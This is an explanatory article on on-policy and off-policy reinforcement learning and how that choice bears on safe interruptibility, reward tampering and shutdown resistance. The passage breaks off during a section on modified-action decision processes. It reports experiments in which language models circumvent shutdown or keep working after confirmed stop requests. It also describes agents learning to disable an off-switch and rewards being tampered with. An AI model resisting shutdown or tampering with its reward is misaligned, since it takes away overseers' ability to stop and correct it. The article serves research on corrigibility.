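# On-policy and off-policy learning across alignment failures

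## On-policy and off-policy learning explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. On-policy methods learn about the same way of acting that produced the training data. Off-policy methods learn about one way of acting from data produced by a different one. That data might come from an older version of the agent, a human demonstrator, another program, or the agent itself acting partly at random. Both kinds of method were first developed for small problems whose solutions fit in a table. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, in 1989. Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced its on-policy counterpart in 1994, which Richard Sutton named Sarsa in 1996. Developers of large language models now use the two terms mostly to distinguish training on a model's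 own responses from training on text from elsewhere.

The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend, because training includes events that the designers did not intend as part of the task. For example, a person may stop a robot halfway through a movement, a random exploratory move may cause an accident, or a system may find a way to alter its own score. Whether a learner adapts to such events depends partly on which policy it is learning about.

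### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent is in some state $s$, which contains all the information its choice of action can depend on. It takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ (a single number) and moves to a new state $s'$. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the actions its possible movements, and the reward 1 for each box it delivers. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

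The agent's objective is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted sum after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

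$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\;a_0=a\,\right]$$

The subscript $\pi$ is easy to overlook, but it means that an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards, and most of the problems come from this dependence. Stepping onto a narrow mountain path is a good choice for a steady walker but a bad one for somebody who stumbles every twenty steps. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of acting under $\pi$ in that state, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

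An agent that always picked the action with the highest estimated value (the greedy action) would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong, so most agents explore. The simplest scheme, $\varepsilon$-greedy, takes the greedy action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. When an agent explores, the policy that generates the data (the behaviour policy) can differ from the policy the agent is trying to evaluate or improve (the target policy). Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ.

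### Sarsa and Q-learning

Sarsa and Q-learning both keep a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and both correct one entry after each step. Sarsa takes its name from the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning replaces that term with the best entry available in the next state:

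$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\,\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. In both cases, the bracket holds the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of future reward) and the old one.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives forward, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a junction. Its table currently gives driving forward from the first position a value of 8. At the junction, turning left has an estimated value of 10 and turning right 2. The robot would normally turn left, but this time exploration makes it turn right. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Sarsa computes

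$$8+0.5\,[\,1+0.9\times 2-8\,]=5.4$$

and Q-learning computes

$$8+0.5\,[\,1+0.9\times 10-8\,]=9.$$

From one and the same experience, one method lowers its opinion of driving forward and the other raises it.

A single update exaggerates the difference, since the robot turns right only 5% of the time with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions. If the junction's estimates stay fixed, Sarsa's new estimate averages $1+0.9\,(0.95\times 10+0.05\times 2)=9.64$, against Q-learning's 10. Neither method is wrong. The remaining gap of 0.36 arises because Sarsa estimates how well the robot will do given that it sometimes turns the wrong way, while Q-learning estimates how well it would do if it stopped exploring. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that the robot keeps trying every action, both tables converge to the same optimal values.

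Q-learning's update does not depend on who chose the action. Given a state and an action, the environment alone determines the reward and the next state, and the update uses the maximum to estimate everything after that. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the data may therefore come from any source, including older versions of the policy or the logs of a system that never learned at all. Sarsa uses the next action recorded in the data instead of the maximum, so if it trains on another agent's log, it learns the values of that agent's policy.

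The convergence proof for Q-learning applies only when values are stored in a table and every state and action keeps turning up in the data. Modern systems replace the table with a neural network. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that values can diverge when a method combines off-policy updates, an approximate value function and estimates built on other estimates, a combination called the "deadly triad".

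### Policy gradients and the importance ratio

Language models rarely learn a table or a network of action values. Developers adjust the policy directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out the correspondence: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model's own next-token probabilities are the policy. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $R(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The quantity to increase is the average score,

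$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ touches only $\pi_\theta$, and because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the result is again an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the basic method for following it. The model writes some responses, something scores them, and the update makes each response more likely in proportion to its score. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average score, to make the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction.

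The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the average weights each response by its probability under the current model. Responses appear in those proportions only if the current model generated them. Suppose a prompt has a right answer, which scores 1, and a wrong answer, which scores 0. Last week's model gave the right answer 90% of the time, and the current model gives it 50% of the time. Averaging the scores of last week's responses gives 0.9, but the current model's true average is 0.5. A gradient estimated from those old responses is wrong for the same reason. Strictly, a batch is out of date after the first update that uses it.

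The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the probability of a sample under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy $\mu$ that generated it:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Multiplying each old sample by its ratio gives the correct average. In the example, right answers get weight $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$ and wrong answers get $0.5/0.1=5$, so the weighted mean score is $0.9\times 0.56\times 1+0.1\times 5\times 0=0.5$. The correction works only for responses that the old policy had some chance of producing, because a response that never occurs in the data can't be reweighted.

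This reweighting also makes estimates noisier. The ratio for a response is a product over its tokens, so if the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely than the old model did, that response gets a weight of about 21,000. The noise can be severe even in a small problem, such as one with a single state and two moves. Moving left has a 0.1 probability of ending the episode with a reward of 1, and otherwise leads back to the same state. Moving right ends the episode with no reward. A policy that always moves left has a value of exactly 1. If we estimate that value from the episodes of an agent that chooses between the moves with equal probability, each left move doubles the weight, the variance of the weighted rewards is infinite, and the running estimate fails to settle even after millions of episodes.

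Practical methods therefore give up some accuracy for stability. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training, works with a ratio $w_t$ and an advantage $A_t$ for each token $t$ and maximizes

$$\min\left(w_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier than it was at sampling time, it stops pushing the model any further. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops PPO's separate network for estimating values: it samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. The clipped gradient is biased, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes, though classical theory still guarantees improvement when the two policies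 are close enough.

Papers differ on whether a method that needs an importance ratio still counts as on-policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* classes PPO and GRPO as on-policy because the ratio only corrects the minor drift that builds up while the learner makes several passes over one batch. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers an off-policy interpretation, in which the samples need not come from the current model. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) holds that practical systems are inevitably off-policy, since the model that generates responses never quite matches the model in training. They disagree less about the algorithms than about how much drift the term "on-policy" should allow. Staleness, the number of updates the learner has made since the version that produced the sample, would be more useful than either label.

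### Four choices under two labels

So far, "on-policy" and "off-policy" have described two separate design choices, which next action an update uses and where the data comes from. Discussions of alignment add two more.

Sarsa and Q-learning differ in the next action their updates assume. Sarsa uses the action taken, and Q-learning uses the one it currently estimates to be best. A third method, Expected Sarsa, averages over next actions using the probabilities of some policy, and if that policy is the greedy one, Expected Sarsa is Q-learning. "The action taken" becomes ambiguous when something can override the agent, such as a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. The virtual policy consists of the actions the learner selects, and the executed policy consists of the actions that reach the environment after any override. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois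 and Everitt (2021) observe that Sarsa then has two versions, since its next action could come from either policy. The two versions are identical without overrides but learn different things with them. Both can fairly be called "on-policy", and Langlois and Everitt conclude that the label does not predict how a learner adapts. In the earlier *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong also distinguished Q-learning from Sarsa by the next action in the update, in order to ask which learners come to avoid interruption.

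Whether learning is off-policy is a separate question from who generated the data and how long ago. A Q-learning robot that explores on its own and discards each experience after one use still updates off-policy, even though all its data is fresh and its own. Another robot might store past experience and replay it for weeks. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating "offline" and "off-policy" as synonyms, because "offline" means that no new data arrives, while "off-policy" concerns whose behaviour the data records.

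Feedback is normally about the action that was executed. For example, a robot turns left and somebody rates the left turn. In decoupled feedback, a designer instead draws two actions independently from the current policy, executes one, and asks the rater about the other. Both actions still come from the current policy, but the link between an action's effects and its rating is much weaker. A milder separation occurs in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model. The student writes a response, and the teacher has its own probabilities for the next token at each position. The most common variant, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), scores only the token that the student chose. If the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.4 and the student gave it 0.1, the difference of logarithms is about +1.4 and the token becomes more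 likely. Other variants compare the two models over many candidate tokens, so the student also gets feedback on tokens it didn't choose.

The last choice arises for agents that plan. A planner uses a model of the world to predict what will follow an action, which requires an assumption about which policy will choose the later actions. For example, a household robot might be deciding whether to open the door to a technician who is going to reprogram it. The robot can assume that its present policy will stay in charge, in which case the reprogramming doesn't affect the value it calculates for opening the door. Or it can predict how it will behave once reprogrammed and value opening the door accordingly. Neither calculation needs samples of experience, so the usual definition of on-policy learning does not determine which one the robot performs. Among the learners above, the first calculation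 most resembles the standard that Orseau and Armstrong set, which is that even after many interruptions, the agent should act as if it will never be interrupted again.

### Where language-model methods fall

For language models, the labels nearly always refer to where the data came from, and Zhao and colleagues classify methods mainly by this. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because the model learns to reproduce responses written by people or other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) in its usual form is also off-policy. It uses a fixed dataset of paired responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Online DPO keeps that objective but is on-policy, because the current model writes new pairs for a judge to compare. PPO and GRPO are also on-policy, with the reservation about drift.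 In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher provides guidance along it, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Training the student on text written by the same teacher would be off-policy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that "on-policy" here specifies the source of the training histories, and that the form of the feedback can vary in either setting. On-policy distillation can also reuse a batch. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), for example, freezes the sampling policy during each update and applies a clipped ratio, much as PPO does.

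### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

All of these methods push behaviour towards whatever earns reward, but reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. Orseau and Armstrong cite a simpler case, a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The program used a move that the scoring rule had failed to rule out, without changing the scoring itself.

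In reward tampering, the system influences the process that produces its reward or feedback instead of doing the task. Examples include a cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor and a chatbot that persuades its human rater to give it a higher score. The standard formalism doesn't account for this because it places the computation of reward outside the agent and assumes the agent can't alter it at will. In practice, computers and people produce the reward, and an agent's actions can affect both.

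Authors use "wireheading" less consistently. The word alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. Many writers treat it as a synonym of reward tampering, and some count both as varieties of reward hacking. It is useful to distinguish a narrower sense, in which a system wireheads when it pursues its own reward signal as an end in itself. Wireheading in this sense depends on the system's goal, whereas tampering depends on its behavior, so either can occur without the other. A robot might cover its sensor because training happened to reinforce that movement, even if it has no internal representation of reward. A system that pursued only its reward signal might do its job faultlessly for years if honest work remained the surest way to keep the signal high.

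## Interruption: which learners come to avoid the stop button

A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Its owners care more about the boxes outside, so carrying one in earns a reward of 1 and sorting earns 0.6. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, an operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, and the trip earns nothing. Outdoor trips therefore earn an average reward of 0.5, so a robot that learns from its results will stay inside and sort, although the owners never changed the task.

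Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, and use this example to ask how an operator can intervene during training without biasing what the agent learns. Learning to stay indoors is a mild outcome, but an agent that expects reward from actions that an interruption would prevent might learn to disable the button. If being stopped earned more reward than working, the agent would learn to provoke the operator into stopping it. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward for each interruption. In the 2016 paper, he and Orseau instead leave the rewards unchanged and change how training represents the interruption.

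### Interruption as a forced action

If the designers treat the operator's intervention as an event in the environment, like the rain, then going outside leads to a wasted trip half the time, and staying inside is the best policy. Q-learning would find that policy just as Sarsa would, because the interruption has become part of the task.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore move the interruption into the agent by having a different policy temporarily choose its actions. In the warehouse, instead of a person picking up the robot, a command makes it drive itself indoors. In the training data, it looks as if the robot reached the rain and chose to turn back. The environment still responds to each action as before, so a learner that can distinguish the action taken from the best one available can still learn the original task.

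An interruption scheme has three parts. The trigger $I$ determines whether the current situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a stop signal or because a sensor has detected a cliff edge. The imposed policy $\pi^{INT}$ chooses the actions during the interruption. The third part, $\theta_t$, is an upper bound on the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect at time $t$. Together they turn the agent's own policy $\pi$ (the base policy) into the policy it executes:

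$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid h)+(1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. It is easy to misread $\theta_t$ as the chance that somebody presses the button. It is the chance that a press works. With $\theta_t=0.9$, the robot carries on regardless after one press in ten. The scheme needs these failures because a robot that always stopped in the rain would never find out what carrying a box in the rain is worth. The bound has to rise to 1 over time, so that in the limit the button always works.

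Safe interruptibility compares the agent's base policy with the optimal policy for the original task. It measures the value of each from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every imposed policy, some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 makes the difference in value shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the difference, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. The agent may earn less while people keep interrupting it, but its base policy must eventually perform as well as if it had never been interrupted.

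### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong show that maximizing reward under interruptions can conflict with this standard. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, $a$ earns another 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0.

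Without interruptions, the agent should always take $a$, for a value of $1/(1-0.5)=2$. Always taking $b$ in the first state is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. Now let interruptions take effect at least half the time. Even if we count only the first possible interruption and assume full reward afterwards, always choosing $a$ is worth at most

$$1+0.5\,(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0)+\frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5}=1.75.$$

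Staying in the first state now gives more reward. An agent that does so never enters the second state, so nobody ever interrupts it, and it receives 0.1 less reward at every step than the original task allows. The difference in value stays at 0.2. The agent has found the best policy for a world with interruptions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong want to prevent.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

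Q-learning avoids this problem. When the agent moves from the first state to the second, the update adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action available in the second state. That action is $a$, worth 2, whether or not an interruption is about to force $b$. In the first state, the estimate for $a$ therefore converges to $1+0.5\times 2=2$, and the estimate for $b$ to $0.9+0.5\times 2=1.9$. Interruptions change how often the agent takes each action, but the values it converges to depend only on the rewards and transitions, provided that every action continues to be taken in every state.

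Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that guarantee this. If the agent has visited a state $n$ times, it can explore there with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and let interruptions fail with probability $1/\sqrt n$. With two actions, the chance that the agent randomly tries a particular action without being interrupted is then at least $1/(2n)$ per visit, or 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 visits. These chances shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the agent tries the action infinitely often.

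Sarsa uses the next action that the agent actually takes, so its table converges to a different set of values. For a next state $s'$ in which the trigger is on, the update on average adds

$$\gamma\left[\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{INT}}Q(s',a')+(1-\theta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

The first term makes the value of the preceding choice depend on the value of the forced action. Ordinary exploration has a similar effect on Sarsa, but exploration fades, whereas interruptions become more reliable. In the example, the maximum value of $a$ in the first state falls to 1.5 as $\theta$ approaches 1. Sarsa therefore settles on $b$ and avoids the state where interruptions happen.

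The repair, Safe Sarsa, changes one term:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Safe Sarsa is the version of Sarsa that learns about the virtual policy. Its update takes the next action $a'$ from the base policy, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. In the second state, the update nearly always uses $a$, because that is what the agent would have chosen. Once exploration fades, Safe Sarsa's table converges to the same values as Q-learning's. So a learner that is on-policy with respect to its own choices can be safely interruptible, although the paper presents the result as a benefit of off-policy learning.

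### What the theorems assume

All of these guarantees concern the limit of infinite training, so they don't bound how strongly interruptions bias an agent after a week. They also assume a finite set of states, values stored in a table, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That last assumption fits badly with the reason for having a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong suggest, for example, interrupting a robot on the verge of a cliff, but the proof requires the robot to keep trying every action there, including stepping forward, and to be able to return afterwards.

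Orseau and Armstrong do prove one result for a much larger class of environments, all the deterministic ones that a computer program could describe. They show that an ideal agent, adapted from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, is safely interruptible in these environments in the weak, time-averaged sense. The agent, which no computer could run, goes through a list of possible environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, with occasional, ever longer bursts of random action. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. However, the button becomes reliable very slowly. Its failure probability at step $t$ is $1/\log(t+1)$, so after a million steps about 7% of presses still do nothing.

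Practical tests are scarce. In an early informal experiment, the LessWrong user rmoehn ended the session whenever a cart balancing a pole moved too far to the right, and both Sarsa and Q-learning at first appeared to come to favour the left. Part of the effect was an artefact, because uninterrupted carts could cross the line and come back, which added to the time counted, while interrupted carts couldn't. After a correction to the count, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left.

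Safe interruptibility is only one part of corrigibility, the disposition to help one's operators correct or replace one, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit with which Armstrong was affiliated, explained in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to interventions on its behaviour. It has no reason to protect the button, and if the button stood in the way of a box, the agent might well drive over it. Making an agent indifferent to changes in its goals is a separate problem.

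### Several agents at once

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can bias what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, even though Bob never touches the controls and nobody disables anything. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

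Agents that keep adapting to one another may never reach an optimal policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace Orseau and Armstrong's standard with one about individual updates. The new standard still requires agents to explore indefinitely. It also requires that the interruption probability not affect the distribution of the next update, given the current tables and the actions taken. Interruptions can still affect which stable outcome the group reaches, because they change which situations come up most often.

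Agents that observe everyone's actions and store a value for each combination of actions meet this standard with Q-learning or Safe Sarsa, but not with ordinary Sarsa. Agents that see only their own actions fail it even with Q-learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each earn 1 if they pick the same number, 0 or 1. Interruptions force the first agent to pick 0 and the second to pick 1. Suppose the second agent currently favours 1 but picks at random 20% of the time. If the first agent picks 0, it wins 10% of the time without interruptions, but only 1% of the time if interruptions take effect with probability 0.9. Because it can't see the second agent's actions, it lowers its estimate of the value of picking 0.

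Their solution is to signal to every agent whenever any agent's interruption takes effect and to delete those steps from the training data. This works only because, in their model, interruptions depend on the situation and the actions, not on how a step turns out. The LessWrong post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which interruptions do depend on the outcome. An agent can choose a safe option worth 1/2 or a gamble worth 1/3 on average. An operator steps in whenever the gamble goes badly, and the trainer deletes those episodes. The remaining gambles all yield 2/3, so the agent learns to gamble, and the operator has to step in more often than before.

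### Policy gradients and interrupted episodes

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods include REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, so the question now applies to most reinforcement learning on language models. The $\max$ in Q-learning lets the update use the value of a better action instead of the forced one, but policy-search methods in their basic form have no similar term.

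Reduce the warehouse to a single choice, and let $p$ be the probability that the robot goes outside. If interrupted trips score zero, the average score is

$$J(p)=0.5\,p+0.6\,(1-p)=0.6-0.1\,p.$$

The gradient is $-0.1$, so training lowers $p$ until the robot stays inside. Policy gradients repeat Sarsa's failure here.

The obvious remedy is to discard the interrupted trips, but its effect depends on the baseline $b$. An episode changes the policy in proportion to its score minus $b$, so discarding one is equivalent to giving it a score of $b$. Going outside then has an effective average score of $0.5\times 1+0.5\times b$, compared with 0.6 for sorting. Without a baseline, $b$ is 0 and discarding changes nothing. If $b$ is the average of the remaining episodes, it lies between 0.6 and 1, so going outside averages at least 0.8 and the robot learns to go out. Going out is the right choice here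 because the rain doesn't affect what the trip would have earned.

Now suppose that half of all outdoor trips would end with the robot driving off the loading dock, for a reward of −1, and the operator stops exactly those trips. Without the operator, going outside would be worth 0 on average, so the robot should stay in. Discarding the interrupted trips removes all evidence of the danger, so the robot again learns to go out.

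An importance ratio handles both cases. If the stop command fails one time in ten, the learner can drop the interrupted trips and give a weight of 10 to each trip that went ahead despite the command. The completed trips then also represent the ones the operator cut short.

| Treatment of interrupted trips | Rain: a trip is really worth 1 | Loading dock: a trip is really worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | counts as 0.5; robot stays in | counts as 0.5; robot stays in |
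| Discard them, baseline from the rest | counts as 0.8 or more; robot goes out | counts as 0.8 or more; robot goes out |
| Discard them, weight completed trips by 10 | counts as 1; robot goes out | counts as 0; robot stays in |

So a policy gradient can meet the standard in this small case if the trainer makes it off-policy. But the learner then actually falls from the dock every so often, and the weights grow without limit as the button becomes more reliable.

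Language-model training already includes a step that looks similar. When a model uses tools, its transcript mixes text it wrote with text that a search engine or a program returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises training only on the tokens the model chose and masking the rest (leaving them out of the update). An operator's stop message would be masked too. But the update would still penalize the model's earlier tokens for the low score that followed, so masking doesn't remove the incentive to avoid being stopped.

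### Truncated responses in language-model training

By far the most common interruption in language-model training is a length or time limit. If a response reaches the limit before it gives an answer, the trainer still has to score it. We can think of the cut-off as a forced action, an order to stop writing, and the trainer has the same options as with the robot.

Scoring truncated responses as failures teaches the model to finish within the limit. In *PAEC* (2026), the limit was 3,072 tokens, and the share of responses that exceeded it fell from about a tenth early in training as the model adapted. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the limit was about 8,000 tokens, and roughly 40% of responses were cut off at first. Overall accuracy rose from the start, but accuracy on the responses that finished fell sharply within the first 100 steps, so most of the early progress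 apparently came from finishing on time.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training recipe, objects that penalizing truncated responses punishes sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking those responses made training steadier and improved results. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks whole episodes that exceed the limits, partly to keep the penalty from suppressing long exploration.

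Masking doesn't always help. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it improved training under shorter limits, but at 32,000 tokens the model trained without it did better, particularly on coding, and wrote more concisely. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear gains from masking at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 it mainly led to longer responses. It also found that, as training went on, a growing share of the overlong responses were repetitive text that never ended. These results suggest that the effect of masking depends on why responses are cut off. A short limit cuts off plenty of good reasoning, so being cut off is weak evidence of a bad response. A response still running at 32,000 tokens has often gone wrong, and masking it keeps the model from learning from that failure.

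Results for coding models in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) fit this reading. Masking every truncated response made outputs grow faster towards the length limit, and performance rose quickly and then declined. A selective mask, which still let the penalty apply to repetitive or incorrect truncated responses, made training more stable and led to higher final performance.

These results are the closest thing to a test of Orseau and Armstrong's concern in language models. They confirm the basic mechanism, in which the policy changes to make interruption rarer if interruption reduces reward. But the interruption here is a length limit, which the model triggers by writing too much, and developers are usually happy with shorter answers. None of these models could switch off the limit.

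### Shutdown resistance in finished models

Some language models interfere with their own shutdown. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad takes the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance.

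Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated the cause in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They used a similar set-up but a stricter test, counting any action other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time with the original instructions, 84% when the prompt warned it about the shutdown, and 100% when the prompt also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. When the shutdown came after the maths was finished, it complied every time even without the clearer instructions. They conclude that the model was trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions, and that this environment gives little evidence of a drive to survive.

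Commenters on the post accepted its data but not its reassuring conclusion. One argued that resisting shutdown because shutdown would prevent the completion of a task is exactly the reasoning that theorists had predicted, and that developers can't write an exception into the prompt for every such case. The reply was that instructions in the prompt can override a goal that came from the prompt, but might not override one acquired in training. The disagreement is about where the motive comes from, which prompt experiments can't determine.

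*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), the broadest recent test, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking that a request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any single set, 11.7%. Without the checking tool and the information about who was in charge, that figure rose to 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0% to 23% on the same tasks. Some of this refusal is reasonable caution about fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in files. But some models carried on after confirming that the request was real, often to finish the work.

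Without the checking tool, the request that models ignored most often was a warning that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop. With the tool in place, Kimi K3 answered the same warning by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Training that gives a score of zero to work left unfinished when the budget runs out would encourage this reaction, but ordinary eagerness to complete the user's task would too, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only goals given in the prompt.

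Carissa Cullen and colleagues took a different approach in the most closely related work on training. As Thorstad describes it, they designed a reward that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer episodes while still doing well within whatever length they get. In small grid worlds, their agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up useful work, since it is indifferent to a longer episode even when the extra time would let it achieve far more. A safely interruptible Q-learner avoids this loss because it plans as if it will always be able to finish.

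We have not yet found a study that tests whether on-policy training on interrupted episodes makes language models resist shutdown. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks with the same random interruptions, varying only whether interrupted episodes are scored zero, dropped from the update or corrected with an importance ratio. They would then give every copy the same shutdown requests, including some that the model could block.

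## Why the label does not settle how a learner treats overridden actions

Q-learning is off-policy and ignores interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa is on-policy and learns to avoid them. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) treated this as a general pattern in which off-policy learners ignore whatever overrides their actions and on-policy learners adapt to it, although a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy learner ignore interruptions too. They tested the idea in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one cell at a time.

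In the off-switch world, reaching the goal adds 50 to the agent's reward and every step subtracts 1. The only route runs through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can take a few extra steps to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but the designers want an agent that walks past it. A2C, an on-policy method that combines a policy gradient with a value estimate, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not.

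In the whisky world, the agent walks towards a pile of gold worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking makes 90% of its later moves random, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow, which uses a Q-learning update, drank the whisky. With Sarsa's update instead, it walked around the flask. Q-learning's update assumes the agent will take the best next action, so it values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold.

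Both results fit the hypothesis, but Langlois and Everitt showed that it fails for other on-policy learners. They found that how a learner treats overridden actions depends on the equation its values and policy satisfy once training has converged.

### A decision process with overrides

Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds an override function $P_A$ to the usual states, actions and rewards. The function turns the virtual policy $\pi$ into the executed policy $\dot\pi$:

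$$\dot\pi(a\mid s)=P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

If a supervisor forbids certain actions, $P_A$ sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others. $P_A$ can also represent damaged motors and random exploration. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network's activations before letting a robot proceed.

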